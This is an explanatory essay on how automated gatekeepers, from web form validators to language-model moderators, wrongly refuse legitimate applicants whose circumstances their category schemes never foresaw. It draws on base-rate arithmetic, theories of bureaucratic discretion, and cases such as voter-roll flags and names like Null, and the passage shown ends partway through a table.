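# How automated gatekeepers turn away legitimate cases they were not built for

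## What automated gatekeepers are and how they refuse a case nobody foresaw

An automated gatekeeper is software that decides, or helps decide, whether a person's request proceeds, is stopped or is held for checking. The request may be a card payment, a social media post, a benefit claim, a job application or an entry on the voter roll. Some gatekeepers are a few lines of code behind a web form, while others are large AI models. Many leave the final decision to a person. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains when the country's rules on automated decisions apply. It covers systems ranging from fixed rules to advanced AI, including software that only shows an officer a score or a recommendation.

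Institutions have good reasons to automate. No bank could examine every payment by hand, and officials who do examine cases by hand are often inconsistent. Software applies one fixed scheme the same way every time. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats this as a direct response to officials' inconsistency. But with a fixed scheme, the institution must decide in advance everything it will consider, and some people have circumstances that nobody listed. A novel case is a legitimate request of a kind that the rules, fields or training data did not account for. A wrongful refusal occurs when the gatekeeper turns away a novel case that the institution's own policy, properly applied, would allow.

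### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a council pays a winter heating grant to any resident on a low income whose main home is in the borough. A woman who lives on a canal boat applies. She qualifies because she earns little and the boat, her only home, stays at one mooring in the borough all year.

The application form first records her details in fields for name, address, type of home, income and energy supplier. The fields, types and labels a system can use to describe a person or an act make up its category scheme, which computer scientists call an ontology. Any detail without a field is left out at this point, and the later steps run without it. If "type of home" offers only house, flat and shared house, she has to pick a false answer or give up.

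Next the software compares the description with a list of permitted formats, a set of rules, another database, patterns from past claims, or a written policy. The result is a category, such as "eligible" or "duplicate", or a score, such as a 0.7 probability of fraud.

A threshold then turns the score into an action. The council might pay claims that score below 0.5, hold those between 0.5 and 0.9 for an officer, and refuse the rest. Somebody has to choose these thresholds by weighing the harm of paying a fraudster against the harm of delaying or refusing an honest claimant. Lower thresholds mean that more claims are held or refused, both fraudulent and honest.

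Last, there may be a way to object. Recourse means changing one's own situation or data so that the same system gives a different answer. The boat dweller could move ashore, or give a friend's address, which would get her the grant but make her record less accurate. Contestation means arguing that the decision, or the rule behind it, is wrong and should change. Sometimes neither is available. In the textbook chapter's example, a borrower could tell a loan officer about a mistake in a credit file, but might have no equivalent opportunity in an automated process.

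### Five kinds of gatekeeper

The simplest kind is the form validator, which checks whether an entry has the right format. Mozilla's *Using HTML form validation and the Constraint Validation API*, a manual for web developers, lists the usual checks: a field must not be empty, must match a pattern, or must stay within a length or range. Its example tests postal codes from a menu of four countries. Swiss codes need four digits, French and German codes five, and Dutch codes four digits and two letters. This is a demonstration, but live systems have similar limits. HM Passport Office's *Names* (2026), guidance for staff who handle British applications, allows 30 characters for forenames, 30 for the surname, and no digits, so Mary Sm1th becomes "Mary Smoneth". If a form requires a house number, the boat dweller fails because she has no valid entry, while someone who lies and gives a plausible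 number passes.

Strict formats do have a use. The UK government's design guidance, *Ask users for Names*, says that a single free-text field fits the widest range of names, but that software then can't reliably pick out the surname.

A rules engine goes further and applies policy that programmers have written as code, such as a rule to pay applicants whose income is below a limit and whose home is a house or a flat. The programmers may make mistakes in translating the policy, or use their own judgment to settle its ambiguities. A novel case can fail because no rule covers it and the software applies its default, or because a rule covers it but gives an absurd result. The textbook chapter cites a system that assessed whether ill people should get a state-funded caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. An official with discretion,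 the freedom to depart from the letter of a rule to serve its purpose, could have corrected this immediately.

A data match compares one set of records with another and reports where they disagree. Forty boats may share the address of one marina, and a match that looks for several grants going to one household would flag all forty. The address is correct, but it makes separate households look like one. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, which covers a large British programme for matching payroll, benefit and other records, rules out assuming fraud or error until a person has investigated.

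Other institutions act sooner. In the United States, many states check their voter rolls with SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security tool that draws on Social Security records. Immigrants often receive a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and PolitiFact explained in February 2026 that the Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to report the change voluntarily and in person. SAVE then searches other federal databases but cannot always find the person there. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that the tool had flagged 74 voters in Boone County, Missouri, as potential noncitizens, and more than half of them were citizens. The county clerk's own staff had registered one of them at his naturalisation ceremony. Missouri had told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone confirmed the findings. Texas announced 2,724 potential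 noncitizens in October 2025. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reported that officials had since confirmed 578 flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 cases for investigation.

Developers train a classifier by giving a learning algorithm many past cases with their outcomes. The algorithm finds the patterns that best predict the outcome, so nobody writes the rule. The outcome may be a human judgement, such as the grade a teacher gave an essay, or a later event, such as whether a borrower repaid. The boat dweller has no energy account, shares an address with forty strangers and buys her fuel in cash. If few honest claimants in the past data share these traits and some fraudulent ones do, she gets a high fraud score.

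*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives four reasons such a rule may not fit someone. The data may include few people like the person being judged. The model may be too simple to capture a pattern in the data, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The rule may be used in conditions unlike those the data came from, as when a tool trained on American criminal cases is used on British ones. Or the inputs may leave out the fact that makes the person an exception. For example, a computer science department that selects graduate students only by undergraduate subject and grades may miss an applicant with years of relevant work.

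The classifier may give such people a confident score, and the council's middle band, which sends uncertain cases to an officer, would then miss them. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that models were both less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs. Adding a separate estimate of how unusual each input was improved the models' performance, so developers can reduce the problem if they measure this.

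The newest kind of gatekeeper is a language model that reads the written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally describes how developers combine an instruction, the policy text and the content under review into one input. The model returns a label (violation or no violation), a probability and its written reasoning, and the decision depends on whether the probability passes a threshold. Staff can change the policy by editing its text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as a major convenience, but warns that models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and formatting, so rearranging a policy may change the results even if its meaning stays the same.

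In principle, this kind of gatekeeper has the best chance with a novel case, since the boat dweller could explain herself in a sentence and the model could connect her explanation with the purpose of the grant. But it may still read the policy too literally. Suppose the policy asks for "a recent heating bill" and she sends receipts for coal and diesel. An officer would probably accept them, but a model might refuse and cite the sentence about bills. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), such citations come from a further prompt after each decision, which requests a short explanation and word-for-word excerpts from the policy. The excerpts give a reviewer a specific passage to dispute, but even an accurate quotation doesn't show whether the passage was meant to apply to people who heat with coal.

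### Novel cases, ordinary errors and bias

Many wrongful refusals happen in familiar cases, where the system has a category that fits the person but still gives the wrong answer. A clerk may mistype an income, or a bug may lose a payment. A sound generalisation can also be wrong about one person. In the textbook chapter's example, an insurer charges more to cover a red sports car because such cars have more accidents, and a highly skilled driver who owns one objects to the price.

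Bias is a pattern of worse treatment for a group that people can name and count. The chapter describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm's developers had used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, so it underestimated how much black patients would benefit.

The difference matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Correcting the file or fixing the bug deals with many ordinary errors. Addressing bias requires comparing error rates between groups and then changing the data or what the system predicts. For a novel case, somebody has to add a category or let a person decide without one. An institution can do well at addressing bias and still do nothing about novel cases. According to the textbook chapter, firms find it relatively easy to equalise decisions between demographic groups while ignoring whether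 the system should be making those decisions at all. A list of under-represented groups also can't substitute for a list of novel cases. Cen and Raghavan note that if exceptions were simply the people missing from the training data, they would be fairly predictable and so easy to handle.

In practice the three overlap. Misjudging the skilled driver is an ordinary error for an insurer that knows some owners of sports cars drive well, but the insurer also had no field for skill, which is how novel cases fail. The naturalised voters whom SAVE flagged fit all three descriptions. Each stale record is an ordinary error, and the errors fall mainly on people born abroad, a known group. The software also had no dependable way to represent someone whose citizenship had changed, so the case was novel to it, though to hardly anyone else, since voting groups had warned about exactly that data. Groups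 that designers seldom meet will tend to bring them more novel cases, so a narrow category scheme can produce bias without anyone treating the group differently on purpose.

### Why most flags can fall on honest people

The proportion of honest people among those a gatekeeper stops depends heavily on how rare its target is, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose a national version of the heating grant receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. A filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would flag 4,500 fraudulent claims and 19,900 honest ones.

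There are 5,000 fraudulent claims, and the filter flags 4,500 of them. There are 995,000 honest claims, and 2% of those is 19,900. The filter therefore flags 24,400 claims, of which 19,900, about 82%, are legitimate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right. With base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

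$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.18$$

The filter flags more than four honest claimants for every fraudster. This is counterintuitive because a flag is real evidence of fraud, since a fraudulent claim is 45 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (90% against 2%). But honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that the two ratios must be multiplied. The result, 45 × 1/199, is about 0.23 fraudulent claims flagged for each honest one.

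Better detection would hardly help, because about 80% of the filter's flags would be wrong even if it caught every fraudulent claim. To make half of the flags right, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.45%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concludes that the false-alarm rate is also what limits the performance of software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

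The filter is still useful. Fraud is about 37 times as common among the flagged claims as among claims in general, and officers can start with 24,400 files instead of a million. The harm to the 19,900 honest people flagged depends on what happens next. They wait a few hours if an officer looks at their claims the same day, but they lose their grant if the software refuses every flagged claim outright so that the agency can stop 4,500 frauds.

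So far, we have assumed that every honest claimant has the same 2% chance of being flagged. We now assume that 1% of honest claimants are atypical, like the boat dweller, and that the filter flags 40% of these atypical claimants.

| Claims | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 |
| Honest, typical | 985,050 | 2% | 19,701 |
| Honest, atypical | 9,950 | 40% | 3,980 |

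An atypical claimant is now twenty times as likely as a typical one to be flagged, yet the average false-alarm rate has risen only from 2% to 2.38%. The share of all claims that the filter sorts correctly has fallen from 98.0% to 97.6%. A filter that flagged nobody would score 99.5%, so accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare. Cen and Raghavan point out that accuracy, precision and most other common measures are averages, so they give no guarantee about any one person. A filter that gave every honest claimant the same 2.38% chance of being flagged would have the same false-alarm rate as this one.

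The agency would have to count the 9,950 separately to tell the two filters apart, which requires a field that identifies them. If it records age and postcode, it can compare false alarms by age and by postcode. But if its form offers only house, flat and shared house, boat dwellers are recorded under houses and flats, so the agency can't compare their false alarms with everyone else's.

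## Arguments about discretion: why a fixed rule constrains more than an official does

If the woman on the canal boat could take her claim to an officer at a counter, the officer could look at her mooring receipt, decide that a boat qualifies as a home for a heating grant, and pay her, even though the form doesn't mention boats. Political scientists wrote about this kind of decision long before software began to make it, and they often worried about how much power it gave officials.

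### Officials who make policy

The best-known account of official discretion is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have wide discretion over what happens to them. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but these workers decide whom to arrest, whom to suspend from school and, to some extent, who gets a benefit. Lipsky argues that their decisions, taken together, are the agency's policy.

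Lipsky thinks better rules can't remove this discretion. Some of the work is too complicated for instructions. No manual, for example, could tell a police officer how to handle every hostile encounter. The public also wants officials to respond to circumstances, including a person's reasons for breaking the law. Adding rules may even increase discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the most basic ones.

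But heavy caseloads can limit how flexible officials are in practice. Lipsky thought that officials could respond flexibly to any one client, but not if they tried to do so for too many. A legal aid lawyer who pursues every possible remedy for each client soon has no time for new clients. Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street*, which draws on eight months of fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, argues that many staff cope with such pressure by narrowing their idea of the job. They may, for instance, concentrate on efficiency and stop trying to respond to individual needs. A fair comparison is therefore between the software and an official who has many clients to serve.

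### Where discretion goes when software decides

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers gradually took over decisions on Dutch student grants. At first, officials judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and set the amount. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print decisions. Printing from templates required standard categories of decision, which led to a standard way of assessing applicants, and this determined what information the agency collected. By the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. Under a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected.

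System designers, legal staff and programmers now decided what the law's vague terms meant when they turned it into code, and Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new street-level bureaucrats. The designers, for example, programmed the rules on travel expenses according to a reading of the law that an administrative court rejected. An official who misreads a rule affects the people whose cases that official handles, but the software applied the designers' reading to everyone.

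The designers' discretion also does little for a novel case, because they exercise it in advance, on the cases they can imagine. They never meet the boat dweller, and if someone tells them about her, they may write a better rule for next winter, but that won't help with her application for this winter.

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, a reply to the theory discussed below, that some discretion survives even in heavily automated systems. They draw on Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, where strict rules governed the factories but could not govern machine breakdowns. The maintenance workers gained a good deal of power because they had the skills to repair the machines. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect discretion in automated systems to collect in the same way wherever the rules leave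 something uncertain.

American sentencing law changed in a similar way without any software. Cen and Raghavan describe how mandatory minimum sentences moved power from judges and juries to prosecutors, who could bring excessive charges to obtain easy guilty pleas. So a rigid rule may leave plenty of discretion but give it to people who don't have to explain how they use it.

### Revising the rule before the decision or after it

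In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) apply Lipsky's theory to software. They argue that an official who meets a novel case can think about what the policy is for and redraw the decision boundary, the line between cases to accept and cases to refuse, before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has. Its developers can at best correct that boundary afterwards, and often do so only because someone has complained.

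In symbols, let $x_t$ be the new case, $d_t$ the decision on it, and $\theta_{t-1}$ the boundary that earlier cases have produced. Then:

$$\text{Algorithm:}\quad d_t = f(x_t;\ \theta_{t-1})$$

$$\text{Official:}\quad \theta'_t = g(\theta_{t-1},\, x_t), \qquad d_t = f(x_t;\ \theta'_t)$$

The official takes an extra step, $g$, using the new case to revise the boundary before deciding. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that even systems designed to learn continually from feedback receive it only after they have acted. By then the software may have decided hundreds of thousands of cases.

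Alkhatib and Bernstein give Facebook's ban on nudity as an example. In 2008 mothers protested because Facebook had acted against photos of them breastfeeding, and the company changed its policy to allow such photos. Its moderation team then had to decide whether a photo counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The team debated the implications of each option, looked for a rationale, and decided where the boundary should be. Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity. Alkhatib and Bernstein write that the algorithm now removes some of these photos based on its training, without anyone debating the case first.

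Alkhatib and Bernstein's example supports a weaker claim than the one they draw from it: people can revise a boundary before deciding a case if they have the time and authority to do so. The people who reflected were making policy for the whole company, and a moderator with a long queue of photos may have little more freedom than the software. Facebook also made the original exception only after it had acted against the photos and mothers had protested, so a human organisation revised its boundary after the decision, as Alkhatib and Bernstein say an algorithm's developers must.

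The argument is more convincing where extra data would not help. On websites that pay people for small tasks, software often scores an answer by comparing it with other workers' answers or with a model answer. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that the software can't distinguish a novel answer from a wrong one and may refuse to pay for either, whereas a foreman could look at the work itself. YouTube's software withheld advertising from videos with "transgender" in the title, but allowed it on the same videos once their creators removed the word. Training data always come from the past, and people had since begun to discuss the subject much more openly.

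Rare combinations of traits create a similar difficulty. If six independent traits each describe one person in ten, all six will occur together in one person in a million. A file of 100,000 past cases would probably contain nobody like that, and a file ten times as large would contain one on average. An official doesn't need a previous example, because she can ask the person in front of her to explain their situation.

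### Whether the argument covers language models

Alkhatib and Bernstein say their claim would no longer hold if software showed some capacity to reflect, before deciding, on the novelty of an unusual case and on what its decision might imply. In 2019 they saw nothing in newer machine-learning methods that challenged their assumptions.

Language models that reason before answering now do something similar. They write out intermediate steps, and their answers can depend on those steps as well as on the policy and the claim. One step could be working out what the heating grant is for.

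Discretion is better judged by whether the details of a case can change the standard that decides it than by whether the decision method was fixed in advance. In form validators, rules engines and ordinary classifiers, the details can't change the standard, so these systems are still more constrained than an official. In a reasoning model they can in principle, and only experiments can establish how often they do. Training sets the model's internal numbers and a single case doesn't alter them, but this doesn't distinguish the model from an official who always revises the boundary by the same method. Her decisions also follow from the case and a method that existed before it.

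The official keeps some advantages even if the model reasons well. She will probably remember accepting one boat when the next boat dweller applies. The model starts again from the same internal numbers, unless the agency supplies a file of past decisions with each new claim. The agency may also have told the model to follow the policy strictly, or allowed it no answers except "approve" and "refuse". An official with an awkward case can usually pass it to someone more senior. And if the model writes its explanation after deciding, as in the moderation system described earlier, the explanation can't have improved the decision.

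### Activities that change so that software can record them

A model can't take into account a fact that never reaches it. Philip Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) is about how facts get into computers. In what Agre calls "capture", an organisation rearranges an activity so that computers can track it. The organisation divides the activity into units that the system can record and specifies how they may fit together, which Agre calls a grammar of action. He contrasts capture with the common idea of surveillance as watching, in which somebody observes an activity that goes on as before.

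Suppose a home-care company requires staff to log each visit as a sequence of arriving, washing, feeding and leaving. A carer who spends half an hour calming a frightened man has to log the time under a task she didn't do, or leave it out. If her pay depends on the log, she also has a reason to spend less time calming people. *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (Hildebrandt, 2019) takes from Agre the point that capturing data intervenes in an activity as well as recording it. The Dutch student grants fit this description closely, since the agency's wish to print its letters by computer eventually changed what it asked students.

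Organisations have a practical reason to do this. In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) finds that devices meant to respond to their surroundings face difficult design trade-offs when they depart from the capture model. A company that let carers describe visits in their own words would lose less information, but would find it harder to total the hours or notice a missed meal.

Hildebrandt argues more broadly that the self is "incomputable", meaning that the same person could be computed from behavioural data in several ways, with different identities as the result. She doesn't reject machine learning, but she wants the people it affects to help design it and to be able to contest its results. Her argument about identity is a good reason to distrust any single category scheme, including the one in an official's paper file. It helps less in deciding whether a particular refusal was wrong.

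The legal scholar Roger Brownsword also distinguishes a rule, which a person may break and then answer for, from a technical barrier, which removes the option. In Bovens and Zouridis's account, Dutch speeding fines moved some way from a rule towards a barrier. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras photographed speeding cars and a computer issued fixed fines. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but a missing sign no longer reduced the fine.

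Even so, a driver with an injured child in the car could speed to the hospital and accept the penalty. A device that held every car to the limit would take away that choice, and a required field on a web form is a barrier of the same kind. On a paper form, the boat dweller could cross out "house number" and write "boat", and an officer would have to deal with it. She can't submit the web form until she enters something it accepts. Such barriers are easier to justify where a later penalty can't undo the harm, as when a bank stops a transfer that would empty a customer's account.

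### The case for fixed rules

The Dutch grant officials did not always use their freedom well. Bovens and Zouridis report that the agency might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Software that calculates a grant from income data leaves no room for such judgments. When the rule is published, people also know in advance what they will receive and have something definite to appeal to if they receive less. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply coded rules.

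Prejudice extends beyond a few bad officials. Lipsky argues that overworked staff need a quick way to sort their clients and draw on the stereotypes of the wider society to do it. He cites a study of Chicago emergency rooms in which black patients waited about three minutes longer than white patients, mainly when they had minor conditions and the room was busy. Discretion also favours people who ask for it. Alkhatib and Bernstein, who do not present officials as models of fairness, note that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions. An agency that grants exceptions on request could therefore favour men even if no official intends it.

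A simpler rule would handle some novel cases better than a sympathetic official would. If the council paid the heating grant to every resident below an income limit, whatever their type of home, the boat dweller would get her money automatically. She is refused because of a condition about housing that does little to serve the grant's purpose. Removing it would help every boat dweller, including those who would never think of arguing with an official. But a council can't drop every condition, and it may not know which ones wrongly exclude people.

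Defenders of automation also argue that officials would have more time for difficult cases if software handled the routine ones. An officer who no longer had to open thousands of ordinary claims could plausibly spend an hour with the boat dweller. But the Dutch agency did not use its savings this way at first. It kept a few officials for objections and appeals, while the rest of the work became like a conveyor belt. Many students complained, and poor service was one reason for a large reorganisation around 1996.

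Lipsky argues that other clients tend to absorb any spare capacity. He also describes programmed lessons that schools introduced to let teachers work more intensively with some pupils. Critics later found that the lessons had eliminated teachers' feedback and encouraged regimentation. Automation can free officials' time, but managers decide whether to spend it on hard cases, on a larger caseload or on cutting staff.

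### What a right to be an exception would cost

Cen and Raghavan try to protect people whom data-driven rules don't fit without abandoning the rules. The four sources of exceptions described earlier are known as sampling bias (too few similar people in the data), low model capacity (a model too simple for the pattern), distribution shift (use in conditions unlike those the data came from) and partial observability (missing facts). Designers can't list all the resulting exceptions in advance, because if they could, they would correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan therefore propose that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule fits a given person, and should impose a harmful decision only after taking enough care to rule out that the person is an exception. The care required increases with the harm.

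One of their three tests is individualization, the extent to which the rule uses relevant information about the person. More detail usually helps, but it can backfire. If a medical tool predicts a patient's outcome from similar past patients, adding a lifetime of heights and weights to the comparison leaves fewer similar patients.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so better information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if we know everything we could know at the time. For example, a student's results will depend on friends she hasn't met yet. The more harm a decision can do, the less uncertainty is acceptable. In Cen and Raghavan's extreme example, no prediction made at birth, however well informed, could justify confining a baby for life to prevent a future murder.

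These tests apply to how an institution decides, so it can fail them even when its answer is correct. A sentencing tool that tossed a coin would sometimes give the correct sentence, but any court that used it would violate the right. A careful institution may make mistakes without violating it. Testing the process helps people who can't prove that a decision was wrong, such as a defendant refused bail, who has no way to show that he would have come to court.

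The uncertainty test is weakest where a fact is missing. A classifier may give the boat dweller a confident score, so the agency can't rely on the software's own estimate of its uncertainty. It would need another way to identify doubtful cases, such as asking applicants to mention anything the form left out.

Whether an agency can afford to provide the right depends largely on which decisions it covers. In the national version of the heating grant, spending twenty minutes on each of the 1,000,000 claims would take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 208 officers working 1,600 hours a year. Cen and Raghavan ask for care before a decision inflicts harm, so the agency could pay the unflagged claims automatically and read only the 24,400 that the filter flagged. That would take about 8,100 hours, or five officers. A large agency could afford this, provided that the officers had the authority to approve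 a claim for a boat and didn't simply confirm the filter's score.

An institution that refuses millions of minor requests a day might not have even twenty seconds to consider each one. Cen and Raghavan allow for this by accepting cursory consideration where the risk of harm is low. But the institution has to judge that risk from the same limited record. When a bank declines a card payment, it may not know whether the customer is buying a coffee or paying for the last train home, which would make the refusal more serious.

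They also suggest a procedure for disputes, adapted from American employment discrimination law. The person affected would first show that the decision failed one of the tests. The institution could reply that it could not have decided differently without spending significant resources or harming others disproportionately. The person could still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids both problems.

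The effect of the right would depend largely on how courts treated the reply about resources. Institutions usually automate because individual consideration is expensive, so nearly all of them could give that reply. The right would protect few people if courts accepted it readily, but institutions might abandon filters that catch a good deal of fraud if courts routinely rejected it. The boat dweller would have a fairly strong case, because she could propose adding a text box to the form and having an officer read the entries from people the software was about to refuse. Someone whose post a platform had removed would find it harder to suggest a remedy that the platform could afford to offer everyone.

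## Studies of forms and records: how categories become hard to change

The council could solve the boat dweller's problem by adding one option to the menu on its form. Historians and sociologists who study records have found that such additions are often slow and expensive, and that people outside the categories may wait years for them.

### What happens to a case that fits no category

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into so they can do some kind of work. An ideal system would sort by consistent principles, put each thing in only one box, and have a box for everything. Bowker and Star examined schemes for classifying diseases, races and nursing tasks, and none met all three conditions.

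Designers often have good reason to leave things out. A 1927 manual of simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which doctors could combine in 34 million ways. Most doctors find filling in death certificates boring, and a complete guide to it would have needed 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each.

Most schemes therefore include residual categories, such as "other" or "none of the above". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes them as a way to discard information that someone has judged irrelevant. The standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand had 77 of these, labelled "not elsewhere classified", for occupations with too few people to be listed separately. Star points out that a purely numerical rule would put the prime minister in one of them. Such a rule would also have hidden early cases of AIDS in the late 1970s, when doctors in San Francisco began to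 see Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer of elderly men, in small numbers of younger men.

The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death, limits how much information is lost when a case has no category of its own. The label "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout it, but never at the top level, so an unusual case is at least recorded near similar ones.

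A badly fitting category does more harm when it controls where someone may live or work. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives conflict with their records. Their most extreme example is South Africa under apartheid, where the state assigned everyone to one of four racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and study. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, and officials denied most appeals. That number excludes people who did not appeal because they thought it was hopeless or too dangerous.

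People may also change to suit the category. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, in which people learn how experts have classified them and behave differently, and the experts then have to revise their description. In his best-known example, multiple personality, patients learned what doctors expected as the diagnosis spread in the United States, and their symptoms changed. A heating grant could have a milder effect of the same sort. If boat dwellers move ashore to qualify, the form's list of homes becomes more accurate because fewer people live in homes it leaves out.

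### Names and addresses that software rejects

Many databases use "null" to mark an empty field, and badly written software can mistake the surname Null for this marker. Nontra Null, a clothing designer, nearly missed a trip to India in 2014 because the consulate's computer couldn't process her name for a visa, according to Government Technology's *What Last Name Regularly Breaks Database Entries*. She now uses her maiden name or a hyphenated one where she can. At work she receives letters and packages meant for people missing from the system, because it records them as "null" too. Digital Trends' *If your name is 'Null,' you may have problems doing anything online* reports that Jennifer Null's husband warned her about the problem before she took his surname, and mentions that people with a single name or a one-letter surname also have difficulties.

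Some institutions invent a surname for people who have only one name. Under *Last Name*, a data rule from Alberta Education in Canada, staff enter the person's only name as the first name and "LNU", for "Last Name Unknown", as the last. The software then accepts the record, but "LNU" wrongly implies that the person has a surname nobody could find. A later data match could also wrongly link several people recorded as LNU as relatives.

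Other forms reject accents, hyphens or spaces. An essay in A List Apart, a magazine for web designers, raises concern about students who can't get past the name box on a standardised test. Similarly, forms that look up addresses in a database may not find a new house or a mooring.

Cases like these explain how a refusal happens, but they are a poor guide to how often refusals happen. A woman called Null is likely to make the news, but nobody counts the people who leave out an accent to get through a form. Even a large collection of complaints wouldn't give a refusal rate without the number of people who tried the form.

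Email addresses are an exception, because researchers have tested websites systematically. The Universal Acceptance Steering Group (UASG) wants every valid domain name and email address to work in all software (*Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group*, 2025). In a 2017 study, its testers tried to register seven types of email address, including some in non-Latin scripts and some with long endings, on 749 websites. Only 7% of the sites passed every test, according to UASG's *New Reports Show Achievement, but Still More Opportunity to Become UA-Ready*. Many sites relied on the standard email field in HTML5, the language of web pages, and UASG's *Universal Acceptance* identified that field as the most significant problem. One shared component could therefore cause the same refusal on thousands of sites. The share of people who were refused was probably much smaller than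 the share of sites that failed, because most people have a conventional address.

### Transgender people and the British pensions computer

Eden (2023) observes in *Some thoughts on "Hacking the Cis-tem"* that storing male as 0 and female as 1 made sense on early computers, which had little memory. In *Hacking the Cis-tem*, the paper Eden discusses, Hicks (2019) uses British government archives to argue that officials chose many of the limits they blamed on the computer.

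After the Second World War, nearly every working person in Britain needed a National Insurance card, which recorded contributions towards a pension and other benefits. The card listed the worker's birth name and gender, and workers had to show it to employers. A transgender person whose card didn't match their appearance could find it very hard to get a job. From the 1950s to the 1970s, hundreds of transgender people wrote to the Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance, many to ask for a corrected card.

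Officials at first helped by treating the sex recorded on a birth certificate as a clerk's mistake. The government did not accept that anyone could change sex, but if two witnesses swore to such a mistake, the ministry could correct the card. This was discretion of the kind Lipsky described, and it was often unfair. Officials favoured people in white-collar jobs, and some doctors refused to act as witnesses.

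In 1962 the ministry started up a new computer, the EMIDEC 2400, to handle more than 32 million accounts. Staff spent years transferring records onto punched cards and tape. The ministry could have used the move to include transgender people as an ordinary class of account, but by the mid-1970s it had stopped changing their cards. It explained in letters that employers no longer needed to see a card, and that contributions now depended on earnings, with nearly the same rates for men and women. In an internal memo, it gave the further reason that a new card might encourage its holder to believe that the department accepted the change of sex.

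In the computer system, each known transgender person's account still carried an indicator that sent all queries to a special section. This coding also made the account fail a compatibility check, so a clerk had to handle it by hand. The ministry already had written instructions for what it called "run of the mill" cases, so programmers could have automated at least those. Hicks concludes that the ministry deliberately designed the system to make things harder for transgender people.

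The documents support the claim that the ministry had a choice. They are less clear about its motives, because the ministry already restricted access to these files, and a special section may also have kept ordinary clerks from seeing them. Hicks argues that the manual process made delays and refusals more likely, but doesn't count them.

In 2024, British health records still had a gender marker with only two values. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *'The computer won't do that'* (2024) drew on workshops, interviews with a small number of transgender and non-binary people, and conversations with doctors. A patient who wanted to change the marker had to get a new NHS number and a new record with no link to the old one. Doctors copied the medical history across and sometimes lost test results or vaccination records. The health service also used the marker to decide whom to invite for cancer screening,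 so a patient who changed it might not be invited to a screening they still needed. Computer memory was no longer scarce, but many other systems now relied on the marker.

### How a category scheme locks in

This dependence is the first stage of ontology lock-in, in which a category scheme no longer fits but stays in use because data, software and habits depend on it. Once other systems use a field, the institution collects all its new data in the old categories, and developers train models on those data. When somebody proposes a new category, managers find no one in the records who would need it.

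Suppose 4,000 households on boats qualify for the national version of the heating grant. Of these, 1,500 find no option that fits and give up, and 2,500 choose "house" and apply. The agency adds a new type of home only if at least 1,000 claims a year would use it. An analyst finds no boats in the database and 60 in the complaints. The agency decides that boats are too rare, although the true number is four times its threshold.

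The fraud filter could then make things worse. If it flags 40% of the 2,500 claims, officers will have 1,000 to check. They might correctly find that 600 of the claimants gave a false type of home, and reject those claims for that reason. When developers train the next filter on these decisions, it will learn to treat a "house" at a marina as a sign of fraud.

A programmer could add "boat" to the menu in a few minutes. The agency would then have to change everything that uses the answer:

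| What depends on "type of home" | What "boat" would require |
|---|---|
| Payment rules | A decision about how much a boat costs to heat |
| Address matching | A way to tell apart forty households at one marina |
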